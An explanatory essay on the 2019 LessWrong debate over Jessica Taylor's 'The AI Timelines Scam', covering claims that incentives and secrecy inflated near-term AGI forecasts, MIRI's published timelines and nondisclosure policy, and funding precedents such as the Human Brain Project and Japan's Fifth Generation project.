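# The 2019 debate over whether incentives inflated claims that human-level AI was near

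## What was the 2019 argument about?

On 11 July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" on the web forum LessWrong. It discussed the belief that machines able to match humans at intellectual work would probably arrive within 20 years. Taylor argued that money, attention and group loyalty push people to profess this belief, and that some who professed it had made their evidence impossible to check by calling it too dangerous to publish. She did not try to refute the technical case for the belief. The essay drew around a hundred comments, then several essays in response, and forum users were still assessing it a year and a half later.

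### Why the date mattered

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Nobody had one in 2019, when AI systems were still narrow. For example, a program that beat the world's best Go players could not read a contract.

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally expressed as a probability distribution rather than a single year. For example, someone might put the chance of AGI at 10 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050, and leave some probability that it never arrives. In conversation people tend to quote only the 50 percent date, but two people can agree on that date and disagree sharply about the next ten years. In this debate, a short timeline is the view that AGI is likely within about 20 years, which for a speaker in 2019 meant before about 2040.

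Beliefs about when human-level AI (AGI) would arrive made little difference to how most people lived, but they affected practical decisions in the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and forum writers who worked on the risks from advanced AI. Many of them thought that AGI could end human civilisation if it went badly. A donor who shared that fear and expected AGI in 15 years had reason to spend immediately on people who could start work right away, while a donor who expected it in 80 years might do better to invest the money or fund something else. For a student, a five-year doctorate would take up a third of the time left if AGI was 15 years away, but only a sixteenth if it was 80 years away. Researchers had to choose between safety methods for systems like those that already existed and slower theoretical work that might be useful only after decades.

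One complication, raised in the comments on Taylor's essay, is that a person can sensibly plan for early AGI without thinking it likely. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about how to spread safety work over time, gave two reasons. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each extra year of work counts for more. Planners also know more about what will be useful in the near future than in the far future. Someone who gives AGI by 2039 a one-in-five chance might therefore put well over a fifth of their effort into that case, and an onlooker who sees only the effort could mistake it for a confident forecast. The answer in the thread was that people should settle the probabilities first and then decide how to weight them, which is sound advice, though an outsider has no easy way to tell whether anyone has followed it.

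### The people and organisations

LessWrong is a public forum about how to reason well. Its membership overlaps with that of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their donations and careers will do the most good. Much of the forum's founding material concerns bias, especially motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion that suits them, often without realizing it. Telling LessWrong's readers that their forecasts came from motivated reasoning therefore meant accusing them of a fault they had gathered there to correct.

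The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit close to MIRI, ran workshops on reasoning. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a large funder of AI safety work.

People and money moved between these bodies. In July 2015 CFAR ran a summer fellows program for MIRI, which an assessment quoted in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* called "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". In May 2016 Open Philanthropy granted $304,000 over two years to a CFAR summer program. By 2019 CFAR spent about half of its staff workshop days teaching potential researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. It ran those programs with MIRI. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's leaders, reported that the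 staff had a standing joke about renaming it the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". A singularity is a runaway change brought on by machines smarter than people.

Taylor's charge was awkward to discuss because the people with views about when AGI would arrive were often the same people who trained the newcomers and appealed to the donors. That isn't evidence that anyone's forecast was wrong, since a group that sincerely expected AGI soon would also recruit for alignment research and ask for money to do it.

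### What Taylor claimed

Taylor put a note at the head of the essay, as is customary on the forum, to say how firmly she held her view. It was an opinion, sincerely held, resting on "highly suggestive evidence, not deductive proof". She then described a conversation with a colleague about an AI organisation, which she did not name. By her account the organisation made three claims:

- AGI is probably coming in the next 20 years.
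- Many of the reasons for believing this are secret.
- They are secret because anyone who learned them could use them to build AGI even sooner.

In Taylor's paraphrase, the colleague admired this as a really good lie, one "that can't be disproven". Taylor thought the colleague had immediately identified the most likely explanation.

The three claims support one another. If an organisation made only the forecast, people would ask for evidence. Appealing to danger lets it refuse, and also makes the forecast sound more credible, because only an organisation that had really found a path to AGI would need to hide it. An organisation could make all three claims whether it had excellent secret evidence or none.

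Taylor then argued more broadly that leaders who promise quick results raise more money, and that talk of a rival about to build AGI first justifies still more funding. She took her examples from two large government research programs. She added that the AI field treats its critics badly, citing cases from the 1960s and from Twitter in 2018. She pointed out that a norm against criticising an approach to AGI without offering a better one would leave optimistic stories unchallenged whether or not they were true.

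She expected readers to ask why she wrote about people's motives rather than the technical arguments. Part of her answer was that nobody can examine those arguments in isolation. Which papers readers come across, and how far they can trust them, depend on the habits of the people who write and circulate them, especially for readers without AI expertise. The date of AGI also depends partly on what people choose to build. And social pressure was already hindering technical discussion: a "well-reputed person in the AI risk space" had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, saying that getting people to think them through might bring AGI closer. She wrote that if she had thought the technical case for early AGI had merit, she would have written a very different essay or none at all, and that she had little to add to the case against it already made by Gary Marcus,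 a cognitive scientist and critic of the field.

### What she said she was not claiming

The essay ends with a list of claims Taylor was not making, which narrows her thesis a great deal. She was not certain that AGI was more than 20 years off. She did not deny that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most recent progress, was a major advance, that narrow AI built with it could change the world substantially within those 20 years, or that AGI would matter enormously in the long run. She allowed that some researchers might have private information pointing to AGI within 20 years, which she rated "unlikely, but possible". She also thought people with technical expertise should keep judging technical arguments on their merits.

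Taylor's most important disclaimer was that she did not think most of those involved were consciously lying, and she accepted that many were sincerely confused. She meant deception that the deceiver does not notice, such as motivated reasoning.

The claim left after Taylor's disclaimers is that social pressures distort estimates of when AGI will arrive, mostly towards early dates. That could be true even if AGI arrived in 2029. Yet a few lines after the disclaimers, she wrote that people were "being duped into believing a lie". She called it a major one, citing a figure that 73 percent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. Much of the anger that followed came from the contrast between that accusation and her careful disclaimers.

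The essay was also unclear about whom it accused. A commenter who worked for MIRI and helped run LessWrong, writing in a personal capacity, complained that they could not tell which scam Taylor meant. The commenter found it quite reasonable to think that the executives' figure reflected inflated enthusiasm for technology, but quite unreasonable to conclude that people worried about dangerous technology should therefore discuss their strategy openly. The complaint has merit, because the unnamed organisation, the executives and the academics on Twitter had different motives and made different claims. Some of the academics Taylor quoted were sceptical that AGI was near, as she acknowledged in a later note to the essay.

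### How the exchange unfolded

On the day the essay appeared, Milan Griffes (2019) posted a link to it under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, that movement's main discussion site, and directed readers to the comments on LessWrong. The link received only two comments, and the argument stayed on LessWrong.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, had a large following in the community, was an early critic there. He objected to calling the honest reporting of biased reasoning a "lie" or a "scam", and promised to write more on the subject. On 16 July he published "Against Lie Inflation", which argued that people should keep the word "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) appeared on Slate Star Codex the next day. It does not mention Taylor but discusses the kind of argument she had used. In October Zack Davis,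 another LessWrong writer, replied to "Against Lie Inflation" and disputed Alexander's reasons for the narrow definition.

Secrecy came up again in December, when CFAR took questions from the public. *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019) promised answers for 24 hours from 10 a.m. Pacific time on 20 December ("AMA" stands for "ask me anything"). CFAR timed the session to coincide with its yearly fundraiser, and a newsletter listed on CFAR's *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future* (2019) pointed readers to both. One forum user asked whether the leaders of MIRI and CFAR, Salamon in particular, had very short timelines and thought disaster highly probable. Another recalled "something of a hush" about timelines among people working on threats to human survival. Taylor had written about an unnamed organisation, but this question was put publicly to named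 people while they were asking for donations.

The last episode of the debate took place in LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasting value. The review of 2019 ran from late 2020 into 2021, and at least one user nominated Taylor's essay despite having argued against parts of it.

### Four disputes under one title

People in these threads often talked past each other because "The AI Timelines Scam" raised several questions at once, and answering one settles little about the others.

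Whether incentives distort forecasts at all was the least contested point. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AGI, for about the reasons Taylor gave. They disagreed about how much a listener learns from hearing about an incentive. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander gave the example of a moon colony: supporters may have watched too much science fiction, opponents may dislike new technology, and anyone can invent a bias to explain away anyone else's view. By his account, pointing out a bias is fair when the bias is news to the listener, when someone can measure its effect, or when a less biased source is available. Taylor's essay does only moderately well by this standard. Her report that someone had discouraged her from writing was news to most readers, but she had no measure of how far the pressures moved anybody's estimate.

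People also disagreed about the direction in which incentives distorted predictions. Several commenters thought that AI researchers leaned towards late dates because they remembered the field's "winters", when funding dried up after inflated promises, and feared another. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinion, including the view that AGI was a long way off, and thought the analysis should include it. Alexander suspected that someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about a bias towards late dates. Taylor said that she could not have written it. Listing the pressures on one side cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on the balance between the two sides.

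Secrecy was also a separate issue. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, and a forecaster may have such information whether or not the forecast is inflated. Someone could think that short timelines were honest and well founded but that hiding the reasons for them did damage, or think the timelines were exaggerated and still not want people to publish plausible recipes for AGI.

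People who agreed on every other question could still disagree about what to call the result. A reader could accept every fact Taylor alleged and still refuse to call it a scam, on the ground that a scam requires someone to run it knowingly. The choice of word had become largely separate from the facts about AI, as Davis's position shows. Davis shared some of Alexander's distaste for the broad use of "lying", but thought Alexander had defended the narrow use with a bad argument, and wrote an essay about that.

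## What had been said about AGI dates, and what was kept private?

Taylor did not name the organisation in her opening story, and readers guessed that she meant MIRI. She had worked there, and in November 2018, eight months before her essay, its leaders had announced that they would keep most of its research private. Vaniver, the MIRI employee who had complained that the essay's target was unclear, said her description did not fit MIRI, though he was speaking only for himself.

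Anyone can check part of that denial, because MIRI's staff published a fair amount about AGI dates between 2016 and 2018. The only evidence of what they and others said in private is people's recollections, some from years afterwards.

### Dates in print

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, reluctantly gave a range for AGI's arrival in March 2016. He called dates the hardest part of the subject to forecast, and said that he did not know when AGI would come and that nobody else had good knowledge either. If forced to work out his probabilities from his own behaviour, he wrote, he seemed to be "planning for a time horizon between 8 and 40 years", or roughly 2024 to 2056. He admitted that he had chosen the endpoints partly for convenience, since he thought he could do very little in under eight years and would probably have to replan after 40 anyway. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI,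 reposted the passage in December 2019 to answer Riceissa, the forum user who had asked CFAR whether its leaders and MIRI's had very short timelines.

Yudkowsky took the same position in a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said nobody had a graph of progress towards the threshold he cared about, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strongly improving itself, so nobody could know whether it was near or far. He added that this ignorance should leave people with a wide range of possible dates and didn't justify certainty that AGI was distant.

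In 2017 he did make an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. The bet is a poor guide to how likely he thought this was. Nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world, so the person betting on it has to take the money in advance, which makes the bet partly a loan.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) is the nearest thing to an institutional forecast. Senior staff had reassessed their views and had come to think shorter timelines more likely. They reasoned that AI research was attracting more money and talent, that leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and that such groups were showing clearer signs of profitability. They also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had beaten the best human players without any large new idea. This suggested to them that AI might need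 fewer conceptual breakthroughs to match people in other areas. A footnote described the list as far from exhaustive.

The figures MIRI gave with these reasons were vague. Its researchers had no consensus, but their combined estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on the world not having AGI by, for example, 2035. On average, they gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Since 2035 was 18 years away, this is close to a direct test of whether MIRI, like Taylor's organisation, had called AGI probable within 20 years. Its published position doesn't match, because putting medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by 2035 is different from telling the public that it probably will. But "medium-to-high" could mean 50 percent or 80 percent, and "moderately higher" means little without a starting figure, so the statement can't be scored as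 a forecast.

Some public forecasts were more exact, so outsiders could debate them in a way they could not debate MIRI's views. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said in 2011 that there was a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2018 and a 50 percent chance by 2028. Commenters answering Riceissa asked whether it would be surprising if he still gave 50 percent for 2028, with about half the time gone. Legg's original figures put 40 percent on the years from 2018 to 2028 and 90 percent on AGI not arriving by 2018. Given only that AGI had not arrived by 2018, they imply a chance of 40/90, or about 44 percent, by 2028. Staying at 50 percent would imply that the news since 2011 had mildly favored early AGI. One commenter believed that Legg still held the view but could not find a quotation.

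Open Philanthropy, the funder, had also addressed the question publicly. Luke Muehlhauser wrote a short study for the organization on what was known about likely timelines, and updated it three times in 2016.

### The fire alarm essay

The most influential public statement from anyone at MIRI was an essay against forecasting, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley put groups of three students in a room to fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped in. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75 percent of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm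 frees them to move, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would ever do this for AGI. People could dispute any earlier sign, like smoke under a door, so those who planned to start safety work once AGI was visibly close would never start.

In most of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that even insiders can't see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky explained that people who say "decades away" are usually reporting a feeling of not knowing how to do something, and that the feeling stays the same until very near the end. He added that the people at the front of a field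 make the breakthrough, while everyone else uses average knowledge to judge how far away it is.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the eminent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers, unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Yudkowsky concluded that the confident claims that AGI was decades away were not based on any model. As further evidence he cited a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Those asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation gave a 50 percent chance of it within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked when machines would do every task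 better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 percent chance of it within 44 years.

This is good evidence that researchers' estimates were flimsy, but weaker evidence about whether they were too early or too late. Flight and fission both came sooner than an expert expected, but we can't tell from two well-known surprises how often "decades away" turns out to be right. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he noted that people had also been saying "fifty years" back when it was true.

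The essay counts partly against Taylor's charge, because Yudkowsky did not say that AGI was near. He said that nobody could know, and repeated that this included him. By his argument, listeners should give no special weight to an insider who claims to know that AGI is close, because they cannot tell the rare person with real foresight from a habitual enthusiast. But the essay also gives the charge some support. Yudkowsky told readers that a lack of visible progress should not reassure them, because the leading project might have knowledge that they lacked, and he hoped that such a project would not publish its theories before proving them. Readers who accept this lose one of the ordinary ways to notice that a prediction of imminent AGI is turning out wrong.

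MIRI circulated the essay widely. Its *October 2017 newsletter* included an extract that ended with the choice between acting despite the uncertainty and not acting. The *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* referred donors to the essay and the April statement for the institute's new views on timelines.

### A date passed on by a friend

Ray Arnold (2018) gave shorter, more personal estimates in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, posted on LessWrong in January 2018. He wrote that in 2016 he would have guessed AGI was 25 to 100 years away, but that 10 years now seemed plausible to him, 20 "quite possible" and 30 "quite likely".

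Arnold listed some evidence for his estimate, including how quickly neural networks had gone from worse than people to far better at particular games. He also named what he thought was the best argument on the other side, Sarah Constantin's case that AI systems still lacked concepts and deliberate thought. But he called it somewhat embarrassing how much of his estimate came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and he saw a decent chance that those people were copying one another.

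The second half of the post paraphrases several conversations with Andrew Critch, a researcher who had been involved with MIRI and had founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to human survival. Arnold wrote it in the first person as Critch. Critch advised people with three years of comfortable savings to quit their jobs and study AI full time. In the paraphrase, he expects "serious changes of some sort over the next 10 years" and thinks "we may only have 10 years left". The first phrase describes something well short of AGI, and the second is qualified by "may". Someone retelling the conversation could easily have dropped both qualifications.

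Arnold also wrote that the smart people he knew seemed to agree that there was a reasonable chance of AGI within ten years, but disagreed about whether to call it likely or just possible. His account, which he published under his own name, is the best contemporary record of what people in this circle were telling each other.

### What MIRI kept secret

MIRI announced each stage of its secrecy. In the April 2017 statement, it made some exploratory research private until at least late that year. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, made this the general rule in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), which other staff helped write. Most results would now stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) mentioned the policy again on 31 May 2019, six weeks before Taylor's essay.

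Danger was one of several reasons for the policy. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. Researchers at closed retreats had reported that they could think more freely when they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Assessing Taylor's charge requires knowing what the policy covered and how it related to dates.

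MIRI's nondisclosure policy covered research results. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for better answers, that would be easier to understand and control than existing machine learning. Soares worried that a success might also help people build more powerful AI, and he explained this by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a computer's calculations and doesn't make anything faster, so anyone who discovered it could publish safely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but the inventors of modern machine learning relied on it. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

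Soares wrote that publishing MIRI's theoretical results was most dangerous if AGI was a long way off. If existing methods were already on the brink of AGI, the results would have little time to influence how anyone built it. Many people at MIRI thought short timelines "at least plausible", but there was significant disagreement, and Soares was not willing to adopt a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. MIRI's published case for secrecy therefore depended on taking long timelines seriously, whereas Taylor's unnamed organisation said that AGI was near and that its evidence for this was too dangerous to share.

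Vaniver had a good case on the public record. MIRI had not publicly called AGI within 20 years probable. It had published reasons for its change of view in 2017, and it said it was withholding research because of danger, without saying that it was withholding evidence about dates. But the record isn't enough to clear MIRI completely. MIRI acknowledged that its list of reasons was incomplete, and researchers who know of unpublished results may let those results affect their forecasts. The 2018 document also had an urgent tone. Soares called haste "essential" and said that many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. A reader could conclude from it that people at MIRI knew something the public didn't.

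### What people remembered of private talk

Riceissa's question in December 2019 was about this gap. Riceissa had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were highly confident that AGI was close. Bensinger and Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, answered with most of the public statements described above. Riceissa had already seen them all and replied that they did not sound like the private information. One respondent said he had understood the question as whether staff gave any weight to short timelines, which they had openly said they did. Riceissa described only one of the two private examples as posted in public, so nobody else in the thread could compare the other with the record.

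Pace supported part of Riceissa's suspicion. In his experience, many well-informed people explicitly recommended not sharing information about timelines, and he mentioned Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He found this strange in a community that had published its reasoning for over a decade. He guessed that much of the secrecy came from companies like DeepMind, which had visitors sign confidentiality agreements. He also thought Yudkowsky had done more than almost anyone to explain his reasoning about dates publicly. He did not think he had ever talked about timelines with anyone at CFAR, the organisation taking the questions.

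The same thread shows how poor some of the evidence was. One commenter had believed for about two years that everyone at MIRI had come away from an AI conference scared by talk of short timelines. The commenter had heard this from people who attended, never from anyone at MIRI, and had rarely heard anything to contradict it.

Taylor described her time at MIRI in a 2021 account and in the discussion that followed. She had liked the institute in 2015 and 2016 but thought things went wrong in 2017, the year its staff said they had moved towards earlier dates for AGI. She described herself as a dissident in that period and said her disagreement about timelines was long-standing. She still thought people were frightening themselves with the belief that the world would end soon. Another participant agreed that something substantial had changed at MIRI in about 2017, but thought fairly short timelines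 were justified. That person's own timelines were much shorter than Taylor's but still "on the longer end" of what people at MIRI tended to think. This is one person's remark from 2021, when views may have changed again, but it suggests that MIRI's staff tended to expect AGI sooner than a reader of the 2017 statement would have supposed.

Soares also replied to Taylor. He believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he recognised some of the conversations and thought she had misunderstood him, as he said had happened regularly while they worked together. In one case, he thought she might have heard "we" as meaning MIRI when he meant humanity. His example was about plans for using AI, not dates, but statements about dates would be just as easy to garble. Four years later, two honest colleagues could remember the same sentence differently, one as "we should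 act as if we have ten years" and the other as "we have ten years".

The most direct testimony about confidential timelines came in 2025, during a dispute over Open Philanthropy's past forecasts. A participant recalled attending a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously and demanded confidentiality about it. They feared that if they spoke openly, other people would conclude that AI was important to get into, without also concluding that it was dangerous.

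If the recollection is accurate, it confirms Taylor's allegation, which MIRI's documents don't show, that influential people were hiding that they took early dates seriously. In her story they were protecting a recipe for AGI, but according to the recollection they thought the belief itself would speed up AGI development if the wrong people came to share it. The speakers wanted to take short timelines "seriously", which is compatible with thinking them unlikely. This account rests on one participant's memory after seven years, and that person still felt bound not to name the speakers or give specifics.

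In all these accounts, people in the community spoke more guardedly about dates in public than in private. The witnesses knew one another and had discussed the subject for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be. None of them identifies Taylor's organisation or gives a private probability to compare with a public one.

### Planning for an early date without expecting one

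Part of the gap between private talk and public statements may come from listeners mistaking a plan for a prediction. In the 2019 thread, Vaniver illustrated this with Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Antibiotics are cheap and an untreated infection can do lasting harm, so it can be sensible to take them even if you probably don't have the disease. A friend who saw you taking the pills might wrongly conclude that you think you have it.

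Owen Cotton-Barratt's first reason for giving early AGI extra weight is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. This is an argument from diminishing returns, since the first few researchers find the most valuable ideas and the hundredth adds less.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a planner gives a 10 percent chance to an early date, by which people will have done 10 units of safety work, and a 90 percent chance to a late date, by which they will have done 100. Suppose also that one more unit is worth one divided by the total, so the eleventh unit is worth about a tenth and the 101st about a hundredth. The planner multiplies each value by the chance of the corresponding date.

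| | Probability | Work done by then | Value of one more unit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early date | 10% | 10 units | 1/10 | 0.010 |
| Late date | 90% | 100 units | 1/100 | 0.009 |

The planner should put the next unit of work into preparing for the early date, even though they think the late date is nine times as likely. This holds as long as they give the early date a probability above one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

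The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If returns diminish more slowly, so that the value of another unit is one over the square root of the total, the early case is worth about 0.03 and the late case 0.09, and the planner should prepare for the late date. Even when early-date work has the advantage, that advantage disappears after little more than one extra unit, so if everyone in a small field does the same calculation and switches together, they will overshoot. The calculation also leaves out work that grows over time, such as training students who go on to train others, which favours the late date.

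Even so, the argument is sound within its limits, so people's behaviour is weak evidence of what they believe. Yudkowsky explicitly described his horizon of 8 to 40 years as the one he used for planning. Critch's advice to quit a job and study AI could be right even for someone who thought AGI within ten years was only a serious possibility.

The thread's advice to settle the probabilities first helps keep the usefulness of preparing for a date from influencing the estimate of how likely that date is. In the same example, the planner's expected values are 0.010 for the early date and 0.009 for the late one, so the early date accounts for about 53 percent of the total. Someone who spends slightly more than half their working life on the early scenario may start to feel that it is slightly more likely than not, although the original estimate was 10 percent. If they then repeat the calculation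 with 53 percent as the probability, preparing for the early date appears about eleven times as valuable as preparing for the late one, because they have counted its usefulness twice without any new evidence about AI.

Pace also complained that "timelines are short" had become a way to avoid long-term planning. The diminishing-returns argument doesn't support that habit. In the example, the late date is worth nine tenths as much as the early one, and the planner expects the late one.

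## Do near dates bring in money, attention and recruits?

Taylor argued that promises of quick results bring in money, citing the European Union's Human Brain Project, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Cold War "missile gap" as evidence. Some of these cases support her claim better than others, and some of the best evidence about AI companies became public only years after she wrote.

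### How an early date could pay

A benefit is worth more to a funder if it arrives sooner. Someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year should pay up to about $610 million for an invention that will be worth $1 billion in 10 years, but only about $140 million if it will take 40 years. An official or investor may also want to see the result before leaving their job.

Funders usually can't check a predicted date, because the people who know most about a proposed technology are often the ones asking for money, and the only sure test of a ten-year promise is to wait ten years. So funders have to compare promises, which gives optimistic applicants an advantage.

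That advantage distorts forecasts even when all the applicants are honest. Suppose a technology is 30 years away and ten teams estimate the date independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true date, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the funder backs the team with the earliest date, the winning estimate will average about 15 years. With only three teams, it would average about 22. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of what was for sale by the most. A funder who understood this would assume that the winning date was too early.

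Once a team has won a grant, it can come to believe in the near date. It hires people who find the project promising, and doubters look for work elsewhere. The members' salaries and reputations now depend on the project, so they have little reason to look for evidence that it will take another 30 years.

The ideal date for raising money is close enough to excite funders but falls after their next few funding decisions. A promise for next year fails while the funder is still paying attention.

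### Selection, exaggeration and motivated reasoning

Selection, conscious exaggeration and motivated reasoning can each fill a field with well-funded optimists, but they predict different behaviour. Under selection, nobody's forecast changes. People who won funding already believed their early dates and would bet on them, while unsuccessful applicants gave later dates. People who consciously exaggerate give funders an earlier date than they give close colleagues, and they avoid betting on it. People engaged in motivated reasoning give everyone the same date and may well bet on it, but their date moves earlier after they take the job, without enough new evidence to justify the change.

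People who recalled private conversations at MIRI said that staff tended to expect AGI sooner than their published statements suggested. This fits badly with conscious exaggeration, because someone inflating a forecast for the public would publish earlier dates than they privately expected. Selection or motivated reasoning could still explain the staff's views. Some donors may also have heard the private forecasts.

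Researchers who study large construction projects also have difficulty telling these processes apart. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested a conclusion that the economist Albert Hirschman drew from 11 development projects. Hirschman held that planners who underestimate the difficulties usually underestimate their own ingenuity even more, so that things turn out well. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein compared estimated and actual costs and benefits for 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, completed or under way between 1927 and 2013. They found that Hirschman's pattern was rare and that planners had commonly been too optimistic about both costs and benefits.

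Flyvbjerg and Sunstein attributed this partly to innocent ignorance and optimism, and partly to planners deliberately improving the figures to compete for a tight budget. They suspected that motivated reasoning often played a large role, and that it was "not always clear which is which, even to the actors involved". Their data can't show how much each cause contributed, because a database of estimates and outcomes doesn't record what the planners believed. The database also covers projects that went ahead, so selection alone would produce some excess optimism in it. Still, the data make Taylor's general suspicion plausible, because people who win large sums on the strength of a forecast have often been too optimistic, at least in infrastructure, where the engineering is far better understood than it is for AGI.

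Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also warned against choosing cases by their outcome. If you study only successful entrepreneurs and find that they are all optimists, you have learned little about optimism, since the bankrupt ones may have been optimists too. Taylor made the opposite mistake by choosing projects that had disappointed people. The Human Genome Project also had an ambitious goal and asked for roughly $3 billion over 13 years, but it succeeded in sequencing human DNA.

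### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED audience in 2009 that he could simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. He added that the model might be conscious and would send a hologram to talk to the audience. In January 2013 the EU chose his Human Brain Project for an award of about €1 billion over ten years.

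Taylor gave the sum as 1.3 billion euros, probably by mixing up currencies, since €1 billion was then worth about $1.3 billion. The project received only €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article reprinted from Nature. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert panel's report for the European Commission, describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. But the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* describes the same total as "including partner contributions", which supports the lower EU figure.

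Taylor also wrote that people widely considered the project a failure by 2013, but it only started in October of that year. Neuroscientists revolted in July 2014, when they published an open letter attacking its science and management. The letter quickly gathered more than 800 signatures. Taylor was right, though, that Markram missed his target. Nobody had simulated a whole human brain by the time the project ended in 2023. Its scientists had produced detailed brain maps, models that surgeons were testing as a guide to epilepsy operations, and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. Pipa and colleagues judged these results very favourably, but against the aim of building research infrastructure, which is much more modest than the 2009 promise.

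The best account of how the Human Brain Project won its money is Stefan Theil's 2015 Scientific American article, *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. European officials feared falling further behind the United States in computing, and in 2009 they began to set up a competition for "flagship" projects worth at least €1 billion each. A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, picked two winners from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields. Many neuroscientists thought Markram's plan was impossible, so this is close to the textbook case of a funder choosing among promises it can't easily check.

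Christoph Ebell, who had become the project's executive director, told Theil that Markram gave the officials "exactly what they wanted to hear". Ebell said exaggeration grew when someone in a meeting asked for a more exciting draft, the applicants promised more, and then everyone, including the scientists, repeated the promises. He called this a feedback loop and thought the amount of money made it very effective. In his account, people exaggerate knowingly when drafting and sincerely believe the claims later. Markram seems to have been sincere, since by all accounts he was trying to do good science. Ebell had an interest in blaming the project's troubles on its founder and on Brussels, but others saw the same thing. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

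Markram's promise probably helped him win, but it's harder to show that the date did. The Commission wanted ten-year projects, so any applicant had to offer something within about ten years. Before they chose him, the officials had also decided to spend the money, so his promise affected who received it more than how much there was. The other winner, a consortium developing the material graphene, got the same award with a much plainer engineering goal, which shows that applicants could win without a spectacular claim about the near future.

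### The Fifth Generation and the missile gap

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* describes it as an attempt to leapfrog Western computing with machines that would use AI to find out what a user wanted and then do it. The engineers used logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and ran it on many processors at once. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, close to the $400 million that Taylor quoted.

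The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close". Its prototypes could do some kinds of reasoning quickly, using up to 1,000 processors, but the computer industry had moved in another direction and did not want the technology. The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, complained that outsiders had made it look like a failure by exaggerating its aims at the start.

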